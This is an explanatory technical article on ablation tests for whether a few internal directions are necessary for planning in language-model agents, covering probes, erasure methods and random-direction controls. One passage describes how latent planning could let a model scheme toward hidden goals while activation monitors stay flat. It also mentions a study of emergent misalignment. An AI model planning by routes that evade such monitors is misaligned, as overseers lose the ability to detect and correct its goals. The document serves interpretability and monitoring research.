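# Ablation tests for whether a few internal directions are necessary for planning in language-model agents

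## Directions, agents and plans

In an ablation test, researchers remove part of a working system to learn what that part does. In a language model, the part is often a pattern among the numbers the model computes as it runs, and researchers check whether removing it changes what the model writes or does. Many language models now work as agents, taking one action after another in a maze, a web browser or a software project, and researchers have found patterns inside them that seem to carry information about future actions. Such a pattern might drive the agent's choices, or it might be a by-product that nothing later in the computation uses. To test whether the agent uses the pattern to plan, researchers remove it while the agent works, remove randomly chosen patterns of equal size in other runs, and compare how much each removal harms the agent's performance.

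### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block then transforms the list at each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list into scores for the next token.

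An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, so the list is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it, so a much later layer can use it.

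Single entries in the list need not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that act on it to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3). A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, say v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how much of h lies along v, multiply the lists entry by entry and add:

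2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.

The part of h along v is therefore 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 3), has no part along v. If we add a second direction, w = (0, 0, 1), the vectors we can build from v and w form a plane. This plane is a subspace of rank 2 because it takes two independent directions to build. The part of h inside the plane is (1.2, 1.6, 3). When researchers speak of "a few directions" in a real model, they mean a subspace of perhaps rank 1 to 10 in a space of thousands of dimensions. Such a subspace has a tiny share of the dimensions but can contain a much larger share of an activation's length.

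*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to setting sliders, one for each of thousands of directions. This comparison rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features (properties of the input or output that a person could name) as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. A test that ablates planning directions requires only the weak version, but plans must be among the features that are approximately directions.

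It is not safe to assume that a plan lies along a single direction in a model's activations. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that six standard methods all failed to redirect the rhymes of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, although one of them, steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations), did work for factual recall. The paper concludes that planning has no such direction. Six failures in one small model fall well short of proving that, and a method that breaks activations into many sparse features did detect the planning.

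Researchers usually search for directions with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as an agent's position in a maze, from the model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction. An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not whether any later layer uses it.

### The agent loop and two places for a plan

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions in an environment over several steps and sees their results. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early description of this loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on its context, which is the record of everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* added "thoughts" to the ordinary actions. A thought is text that doesn't change the environment but is added to the context, where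 it can guide later choices.

Commercial agents run on the same principle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a request to run a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one user instruction. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the user instead.

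Codex also gives the model a tool for recording and updating a task plan. This written plan consists of tokens in the context, so an experimenter can read and edit it, whereas a latent plan exists only in activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent planning from chain of thought, the written intermediate steps that many models produce before they answer.

In a working agent, written plans are hard to separate from plans represented in the model's activations, because written reasoning goes back into the model as input and produces new activations. A direction that a researcher finds after the agent has written "fetch the key, then go to the door" may encode little more than those words. Removing the direction may also not impair the agent's performance, since the agent can recover the plan from the text.

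A model's written reasoning can also lag behind its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid of cells drawn in text. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. The preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning in the median case. The text contained an explicit commitment to a move in 753 decisions, and in 99.87% of these the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. However, this preference is only for the next move and need not be part of a longer plan.

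In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans. They trained probes on the same model in similar grids and could decode sequences of several upcoming moves. Activations from before the written reasoning held more of the longer plan, while those from after it were more specific to the next move. An ablation at one of these points may therefore remove information that is barely present at the other.

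How long a latent plan can last also depends on the set-up. Okcu and colleagues gave the model the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so it had to form any plan anew at each step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the model can still attend to the activations on those earlier tokens until the program shortens the history.

### What counts as a latent plan

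Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by what an internal representation causes. The model must hold a representation of some token or concept t that it has yet to produce, and this representation must meet two conditions:

1. Forward planning: it causes the model to output t at a later position, beyond the very next token.
2. Backward planning: it causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning one that leads up to t and in which t fits.

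A model should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The article comes first but depends on the noun. If a representation of "accountant" is already active and raises the probability of "an" over "a", the model is working backwards from a word it has not yet written. This ability grew with model size in the Qwen-3 models that the paper tested. By contrast, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may well be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may well prevent the later "Austin", but the model would have written "is" in any case. The forward condition holds and the backward one very probably fails, so this is recall without planning.

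Hanna and Ameisen argue that a probe can predict a later token from a model's activations even when the model has not planned it, although earlier studies often treated such predictions as evidence of a plan. Their example is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activations at 4, a probe could easily extrapolate that 10 will come three tokens later, because the current number determines all the others. The model itself needs only the current number and the rule "add two". It can write 6 without representing 10, and 6 prepares for 10 only by being the next number in the series.

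Ablation can also mislead in this example. If a researcher removes the representation the probe relied on, which is that of the current number, the model gets 6 wrong, and then 8 and 10. The later outputs fail just as they would if a plan had been removed, even though the model never had one. Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on the output outside toy cases. In a story-writing test by Hanna and Ameisen, probes on some models could often predict which animal the next sentence would introduce, but transplanting the activations from another prompt produced that prompt's animal in under a tenth of cases.

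Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed a rival definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model chooses each token as it comes. They look for an internal feature that points to a future token, push against that feature at an early position, and let the model continue writing. They count the case as planning if the very next token changes, at least one intervening token changes, and the future token disappears from the output. One advantage is that a program can check most of this without judging whether a context "licenses" a word. But the criterion is looser than the backward condition, which requires the representation to shape the text towards the goal. A push strong enough to turn the output into gibberish would change the intervening text and so meet the criterion. Nainani and colleagues label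 such cases "can't say", along with cases where the future token already appears in the prompt, since the model may then simply be attending to it.

This last exclusion would remove nearly everything of interest for agents, because an agent's goal is usually in its prompt. Both definitions concern tokens in a single stretch of text, so they need adapting for agents. The natural way is to treat the goal as a future state of the environment and the licensing context as the actions that lead there. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, a locked door blocks the way and the agent must first collect a key. Backward planning would then mean that a representation of passing through the door causes the agent to go to the key.

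Fetching the key does not by itself show that the agent planned ahead. The agent solved every run with the locked door, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Some of its success with the locked door may therefore be due more to an attraction to keys than to planning to open the door.

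### Necessary and sufficient directions

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a single direction for both. Adding the direction made a model's responses derail, and removing it reduced the derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one split of the data and from 23 to 5 on the other. Some responses still derailed, so the direction was only partly necessary, which is the usual result.

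It helps to write the idea down. Let S(M, T) be the score of a model M on a set of tasks T, and let S(M, T; I, V) be its score while an intervention I acts on a set of directions V. Then V is necessary, for M on T under I, to the extent that

S(M, T) − S(M, T; I, V)

is large. Each of the qualifiers matters. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a couplet for which earlier work had found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhyme, they found only improvisation, so what one model needs for a task another may do without. A change of tasks can have the same effect: a maze with a locked door calls for foresight, while in an open grid the agent can simply walk towards the goal. As for the intervention, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several ways to ablate a component, among them setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on a different input, and a component may look indispensable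 under one and expendable under another.

A model can also hold the same information twice. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example, an activation of two numbers that both equal y. A probe reads the first number, and the researcher removes it. If later layers also use the first number, performance collapses even though the second still equals y. If they use the second, performance does not change, although the task may depend entirely on y. Removing a direction therefore tests whether the model needs that direction, not whether it needs the information along it. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found such redundancy in a real model. A chosen set of neurons was sufficient to distinguish machine-written text from human text, yet removing the set lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators,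 because thousands of other neurons carried much the same signal.

Practical interest in necessity comes largely from safety. Hanna and Ameisen note that latent planning could allow a model to scheme, or work towards hidden goals, without alerting outside monitors. If an agent's planning depended on a few directions, a monitor could track a few numbers per token, and an engineer could try to alter or delete the plan. Being able to read the plan from those directions would not be enough, because if the model could also plan by another route, the monitored numbers might stay flat while it did so. Necessity would rule out another route, but only for the tasks and interventions tested.

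Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that the computation behind an agent's plans is spread over tokens, components and time steps, and that commitment to a strategy may build up gradually, with no single step at which the decision is cleanly represented. If so, there would be no short list of directions to watch, and removing enough of them to stop the planning might also leave the agent unable to write a valid command.

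## How directions are chosen and removed

Researchers commonly take the directions they ablate from one of five sources: the difference between two average activations, the weights of a probe, the principal components of the activations, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or a subspace trained by intervening on the model. Only the last source depends on how the model responds when an activation changes. The others give directions that carry information about a plan, or along which activations vary a lot, so researchers need the ablation to test whether the model uses them.

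### Means, probes and principal components

To compute a difference of means, researchers sort activations into two groups, such as one from moments when an agent goes on to fetch a key and one from moments when it heads for the exit. They average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction along which the two averages lie furthest apart. The direction also reflects any other differences between the groups. If the agent tends to stand further left when it is about to fetch the key, the direction will partly encode position. Matched prompts reduce this problem. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models represent cause and effect, pairs the question of whether one event causes another with the same question reversed, so little else differs within a pair.

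Researchers fit a linear probe to predict as accurately as possible. Cancelling noise helps prediction, so the probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (s + e, e), where s is 1 if the agent is going for the key and −1 otherwise, and e is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and recovers s exactly, so its weights lie along (1, −1). The difference of means lies along (1, 0), because only the first number differs between the groups on average. When e = 6, the two possible activations are (7, 6) and (5, 6). Removing the probe's direction turns them into (6.5, 6.5) and (5.5, 5.5), so the groups still have different averages. Removing the difference of means turns both into (0, 6).

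With real data, a probe can also latch on to accidents. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

w = c / (σ² + λ/N).

Here c is the component's covariance with the quantity to predict, σ² is its variance, N is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a small chance covariance. The researchers trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict the birth years of named people. They then tested each probe's direction by swapping the components along it between the activations for two people and checking whether the model's predicted decade changed to match.

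The probe without a penalty fitted the data best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as no intervention. A probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained by intervention reduced it to 6.4. The unpenalised probe's direction was 84.7° from the trained one, while the penalised probe's was 26.3° away. Testing the unpenalised probe on new people would have revealed the problem, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In a toy transformer, however, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples about ten times better than the penalised one, yet intervening along its direction still had no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions.

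A statistically significant probe score also doesn't show that a direction is necessary. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes ablations in three models of directions that predicted when a model would give up its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, changed nothing, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and control in a grid-world agent. Its activations were highly readable, but editing them gave only limited control over its moves, while changes to its written reasoning could redirect them strongly.

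Some evidence favours the difference of means. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) flipped each activation's component along a direction to the other side of its average, and found that this affected the output significantly more for differences of means than for the weights of logistic-regression probes. Differences of means can also be more stable. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, those computed from two halves of a 100-item dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.29 for a penalised probe's directions.

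Principal components can be found without labels. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variance at right angles to those before it. A direction's variance can be large for reasons unrelated to the plan. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the top component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the best penalised probe's direction, yet that probe made little use of it. Removing the top components is therefore a poor test of planning unless there is separate evidence that they carry the plan.

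### Sparse features and trained subspaces

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes an activation as many features, most of them zero on any given input, and then reconstructs the activation from them. Researchers train it to reconstruct accurately with few active features, hoping each feature will represent one concept. Hanna and Ameisen used a variant, the transcoder, which predicts a feedforward block's output from its input. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either it directly raised the score of the planned word or that word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They then set these features to zero.

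The autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is never perfect, so substituting it for the activation would disturb the model even before any feature was removed. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a study of image generators, avoids this by adding back the reconstruction error, so that only the intended edit changes the activation.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, trains a subspace by intervention. It starts from a simple causal model of the task. For an agent, this might say that the position of the key and the state of the door determine a subgoal, and that the subgoal determines the next move. The search then works as follows:

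1. Run the language model on two inputs, a base and a source, that call for different subgoals.
2. Rotate both activations, copy the first k rotated numbers from the source into the base, and rotate the base back.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the move that the causal model predicts for the base input with the source's subgoal.
4. Adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.

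The search optimises the effect of swaps. Geiger and colleagues tested it on a small network that classified whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (equal or unequal). Swapping the best subspaces produced the predicted output every time, compared with 60% of the time for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. Researchers must choose the layer and k by hand, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k.

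A successful search does not guarantee that the model normally uses the subspace. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, it could exploit random structure to control the output. The subspace may also encode something simpler than its label suggests. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a subspace that seemed to encode whether "dog" entails "mammal" could be decomposed almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. A "subgoal" subspace in an agent might similarly encode only the positions of the key and the door.

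In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) train a small subspace, without a causal model, so that the output changes as little as possible when they replace everything outside it with an average. They then remove only the subspace. In Qwen3-8B, removing two directions at a middle layer reduced accuracy on short logical arguments to about chance, and in Gemma-4-12B removing one direction was enough. On average, accuracy fell from 99% to 51%, while performance on factual knowledge, word recall and arithmetic hardly changed. Researchers testing planning directions would look for the same pattern, but these arguments took only one step of inference and the models answered only "1" or "2".

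### Subtracting a subspace

Once researchers have k directions, they make them the columns of a matrix V and compute

h′ = h − VVᵀh.

The product Vᵀh gives the amount of the activation h along each direction, and multiplying by V turns those amounts back into a vector to subtract from h. For h = (3, 4, 0) and the single direction v = (1, 0, 0), the amount is 3, so h′ = (3, 4, 0) − 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 4, 0).

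The formula works only if the columns of V are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. Suppose a researcher adds a second direction, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The amount of h along w is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so its part along w is (3, 4, 0). Subtracting both parts gives

(3, 4, 0) − (3, 0, 0) − (3, 4, 0) = (−3, 0, 0).

But the correct result is (0, 0, 0), because v and w together span the plane of the first two numbers and h lies in that plane. The naive calculation subtracts the overlap between v and w twice. Removing v first and then w from what remains also fails, giving (−1.92, 1.44, 0). The researcher must first subtract the part of w that lies along v, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescale it to length 1, which gives (0, 1, 0). With v and this new direction as the columns of V, the formula gives (0, 0, 0). Standard software does this with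 a QR decomposition, which Kean and Boix-Adsera apply at every training step.

Setting a sparse feature to zero instead subtracts the feature's activation times its direction from the vector h. That activation may not equal h's component along the direction. For example, if a feature with direction v = (1, 0, 0) has an activation of 2, zeroing it turns h = (3, 4, 0) into (1, 4, 0), which still has a component of 1 along v.

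### Zero, average or another input's value

The formula above sets the component along each direction to zero. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. If a component is usually near 2, a value of 0 can be a strong and unusual signal, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes, and the activation may leave its usual range. Mean ablation uses the average activation μ instead:

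h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − μ).

Mean ablation replaces the component of h along v with its average. If the average is 2, h = (3, 4, 0) becomes (2, 4, 0). The displacement, or length of the change, is 1, compared with 3 when the component is set to zero. *Circuit Breaking* argues that the average is the best general estimate of a value that is unavailable to later layers. Resample ablation takes the component from another input. If that component is 7, h becomes (7, 4, 0), a displacement of 4.

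The choice of replacement value affects how large a matching random removal must be. For a component with mean m and variance σ², the average squared displacement is m² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling from an independent input. Zero ablation therefore moves activations further than resampling when m² exceeds σ². A larger displacement does not always do more harm. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image-recognition networks, setting directions to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their averages.

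The choice of inputs for the average also affects what is removed. Kean and Boix-Adsera average over neutral text unrelated to their tasks. For an agent, this would remove any information along the directions that stays constant during the task, perhaps including the fact that it is in a maze. Averaging over the agent's own steps would keep this information and remove only what varies from step to step. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also describes averaging over counterfactual inputs, which for the agent could be the same mazes with the door unlocked. Resampling gives the agent a real value from another input, so it may follow the wrong plan instead of having none. This can be informative if the agent's errors match the plan from that input.

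### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Removing one probe's direction often leaves enough information for a new probe to detect. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. Each new classifier's directions are at right angles to those already removed, so the double subtraction described above cannot occur. After 35 rounds on lists of numbers that represent single words, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The paper reports that dozens to hundreds of directions carried gender information, far more than the few that researchers hope to find in a planning test.

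Some of those directions may be artefacts of the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed just the difference of means and got comparable protection against linear classifiers in a single projection, with less disturbance to the other words. *LEACE* (2023) explains why this can work. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The method it introduces, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change:

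h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

The matrix W rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. For a concept with two values, this is the same as measuring the concept with the best linear probe and subtracting the probe's output along the difference of means. In the earlier example, the probe gives 7 − 6 = 1 for (7, 6) and 5 − 6 = −1 for (5, 6). Subtracting these amounts along (1, 0) turns both activations into (6, 6), which removes the information about the key but leaves the noise intact. Removing the whole first number would have given (0, 6).

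Removing fewer dimensions can change the conclusion. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time of BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6, while the LEACE method removed 17 and did the most harm at layer 11. A researcher who used only iterative projection would have misidentified the layer where BERT most relies on parts of speech, very probably because the method had also removed much else.

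The guarantee covers only linear readers, and later layers are not linear. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. For example, suppose a component is always 0 under one plan and equally often 1 or −1 under another. Its average is 0 under both plans, but its square is always 0 under the first and always 1 under the second. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that LEACE can leave this kind of information in a vision model.

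The guarantee also doesn't hold within every subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be erased across a whole set of biographies and still be readable in the nurses' biographies, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction for LEACE. Similarly, an agent's plan might be erased across all mazes and still be readable in those where the key is on the left. Erasure can also remove too much. In a fixed maze, the agent's position largely determines its best route, so erasing all linear information about the route will also erase some about the position.

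### Layers, tokens and steps

The layer where a probe decodes a plan best may not be the layer where removing the plan has the most effect. In the BERT experiment, parts of speech were easiest to decode in layers before the one where LEACE did the most harm. Emneby and colleagues chose layer 8 of Llama-2-7B by trying interventions at many layers. If the chosen layer is too late, the removed directions may carry the output words instead of the plan. At the last layer that Kean and Boix-Adsera tested in Qwen, the "logic" subspace carried the answer labels. Removing it reduced accuracy on factual questions to 0% when the answers were "1" and "2", but had no effect on the same questions when the answers were "A" and "B". A late subspace in a maze agent might likewise carry the words "left" and "right".

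The choice of token positions matters because information moves as the model writes. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) found that probes predicted features of a model's answer well near the start of the response, less well in the middle and better again near the end. Okcu and colleagues found that a probe correctly identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time from the last three tokens of the prompt, but only 13.1% of the time from the last three tokens of the reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen ablated features at the last token of the prompt, while Kean and Boix-Adsera intervened at every token.

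Information removed completely at one layer may return later. The residual stream is a running sum, so a later layer can compute the same information from what remains and add it back. Attention can also bring it in from tokens that the researcher left alone. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that LEACE cut the share of variance in objects' spatial extent that a linear probe could explain from 0.903 to zero after the first block. After the next attention step, the share was 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The measurements do not show whether the model rebuilt the old representation or formed a different one. Other components may also compensate for the loss without restoring the direction.

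One remedy is to remove the direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80, which assumes that the direction represents much the same thing in every layer. *LEACE* instead fits a new eraser for each layer in order, using activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Erasers fitted separately on the intact model and applied together may fail, because each edit changes the input to later layers. Repeated removal also compounds any unintended damage. Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a cruder eraser.

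When testing an agent, researchers must also choose the steps at which to ablate the directions. If they ablate at only one step, the agent may form the plan again from the prompt at the next step. If they ablate only on the newest tokens, it may retrieve the plan from stored activations on older tokens. To keep a latent plan out of a whole run, they have to ablate at every step and on every token the model can still attend to.

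## What a random ablation of equal magnitude controls for

Editing an activation can lower a model's performance whatever the edit removes, because the later layers were trained on unedited activations. When an agent's score falls after a targeted ablation, the cause may be the disruption from editing rather than the loss of a plan. Researchers try to separate the two by repeating the ablation with random directions.

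Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made early use of this control to find out which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase a property such as part of speech from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, and measured how many words BERT still got right. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the targeted removal lowered accuracy more than the random one, they concluded that the targeted directions mattered for predicting words. Otherwise, they concluded that they had no evidence that BERT used the property.

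In the notation for scores used earlier, the comparison measures

excess harm = S(M, T; I, R) − S(M, T; I, V),

where V is the chosen set of directions and R is a random set, with the first score averaged over many random sets. If equal-sized random removals do little harm and the targeted removal does a lot, the harm must depend on which directions the researcher removed.

The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly. Those words were in BERT's input, so its accuracy was high before any removal.

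| Property | Directions removed | No removal | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The coarse part-of-speech result is the most convincing. Random removal lowered BERT's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and targeted removal lowered it by 32.2, so most of the harm was specific to the chosen directions. For syntactic relations, random removal already destroyed nearly all of BERT's accuracy, which left little room for targeted removal to do more harm. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm at this layer.

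If removing the chosen directions hurts performance more than a random removal does, that doesn't prove the named property was responsible, because those directions also carry whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues added the correct label to each edited activation as an extra vector and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for syntactic relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information in the second case. A researcher could run a similar check on an agent by giving it the correct subgoal after the ablation and measuring whether its performance recovers.

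The control works best when the method removes few directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT tests. With iterative projection, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three, a problem discussed in the next section. Mean projection removes one direction per class, so it removed only 12 to 45. Removing that many random directions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points, while removing the targeted ones lowered it to between 65.4% and 86.9%.

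However, the control is very easy to pass when the test removes only a few directions. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found that removing a small number of random directions consistently had no effect on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a planning test, removing one to ten random directions from a space of thousands will probably have no effect either, largely for geometric reasons.

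### Equal rank and equal displacement

Suppose an activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers with a length of 100, so its squared length is 10,000. Its squared components along any 4,096 directions at right angles to one another add up to 10,000, so they average about 2.44. The component along a random direction is therefore typically about √2.44 ≈ 1.6 in size. The component along a direction chosen because it carries a plan might be 30.

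Removing one targeted direction and removing one random direction are ablations of equal rank, but the targeted one moves the activation by 30 and the random one by about 1.6. A difference in harm to planning could be due entirely to the size of the change.

The researcher could instead scale up the random subtraction. Multiplying it by about 19 gives a displacement of 30, but it also moves the component along the random direction from 1.6 to about −28. This is closer to steering than to ablation, because it adds a strong signal in a direction where the activation normally has almost none, rather than erasing what was there. Later layers may respond to that signal as they would to a real feature.

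A third option is to keep removing random directions until the total displacement reaches 30. A random subspace of rank k contains on average k/4,096 of the squared length. The chosen direction accounts for 900 of 10,000, or 9%, so the random subspace needs a rank of about 369. This control is a true erasure and matches the targeted ablation's displacement, but it removes 369 directions instead of one. It removes a little of nearly everything the model represents, while the targeted ablation may remove all of one feature.

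| Random arm | Directions removed | Displacement | Component along a random direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, removed | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| One direction, subtraction scaled up | 1 (overshot) | 30 | −28 |
| Many directions, removed | 369 | 30 | 0 |

If an ablation removes the chosen component entirely, a single random direction can match its rank or its displacement, but not both. Under mean ablation, the difference in displacement can nearly disappear. For example, replacing a chosen component of 30 with an average of 28 moves the activation by only 2, close to what a random direction would give.

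Published experiments often match the random ablation to the tested one only in rank. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small subspace from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model while training it on narrowly bad advice. This reduced the share of misaligned answers (harmful or hostile, for instance) to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. Nadaf notes that removing a random subspace of rank k takes out only about k/d of the activation, where d is the number of dimensions, here 5,120. The study used only one random draw and had no control that matched the amount removed.

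### What different controls rule out

Each type of control tests a different alternative explanation for the harm. If a control does much less harm than the targeted ablation, the researcher can reject the explanation it tests.

| What the control shares with the targeted ablation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Number of directions | Removing any k directions does this much harm |
| Displacement | Any change of this length does this much harm |
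| Removed variance | Removing any direction along which activations vary this much does this much harm |
| Activation statistics of sparse features | Switching off any equally active features does this much harm |
| Fitting procedure, with shuffled labels | The procedure finds harmful directions whatever the labels |
| Being a meaningful direction, but for something else | Removing any information that the model represents does this much harm |

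Variance matters because a direction along which activations hardly vary can give later layers little information about the current input. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) gives an idea of how much fitted and random directions usually differ in variance. It fitted a direction to people's annotations in each of five sets of activations. The fitted directions held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while random directions held between 0.049% and 0.259% on average. Each fitted direction held more than any of the 500 random ones. Ablating a fitted direction would therefore remove much more variation than ablating the random direction it is compared with.

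Researchers can make the comparison fairer by drawing random directions from among the top principal components. *SteerCheck* (2026), which tests steering directions, draws them from the space of the top eight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed subspaces that carried the language of a text and checked whether a previously trained classifier could still identify the language. Removing random subspaces of equal rank left the classifier at 100% accuracy, but removing principal components fitted without language labels also reduced its accuracy substantially in three models. The random control alone would have suggested that only the language subspaces had this effect. Similarly, if ablating a planning direction has a larger effect than ablating random directions, but not a larger effect than ablating principal components fitted without labels, then any high-variance direction may matter as much.

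This control can also be too strict, because the top components may contain part of the plan. If they do, removing them impairs planning by removing the same kind of information the researcher is testing for. To address this, researchers can draw the control directions at right angles to the chosen ones, or measure the overlap between the two and report it alongside the drop in planning performance.

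Shuffling labels tests the procedure that produced the direction. For a difference of means, the researcher assigns the labels "goes for the key" and "goes for the exit" at random, computes the difference again and ablates the result. The shuffled direction is calculated from the same activations in the same way, so it tends to align with directions in which activations vary a lot. It lacks only the consistent link with the plan. In the study of annotated texts, removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels left a probe's performance largely unchanged, while removing one fitted to the true labels made it collapse.

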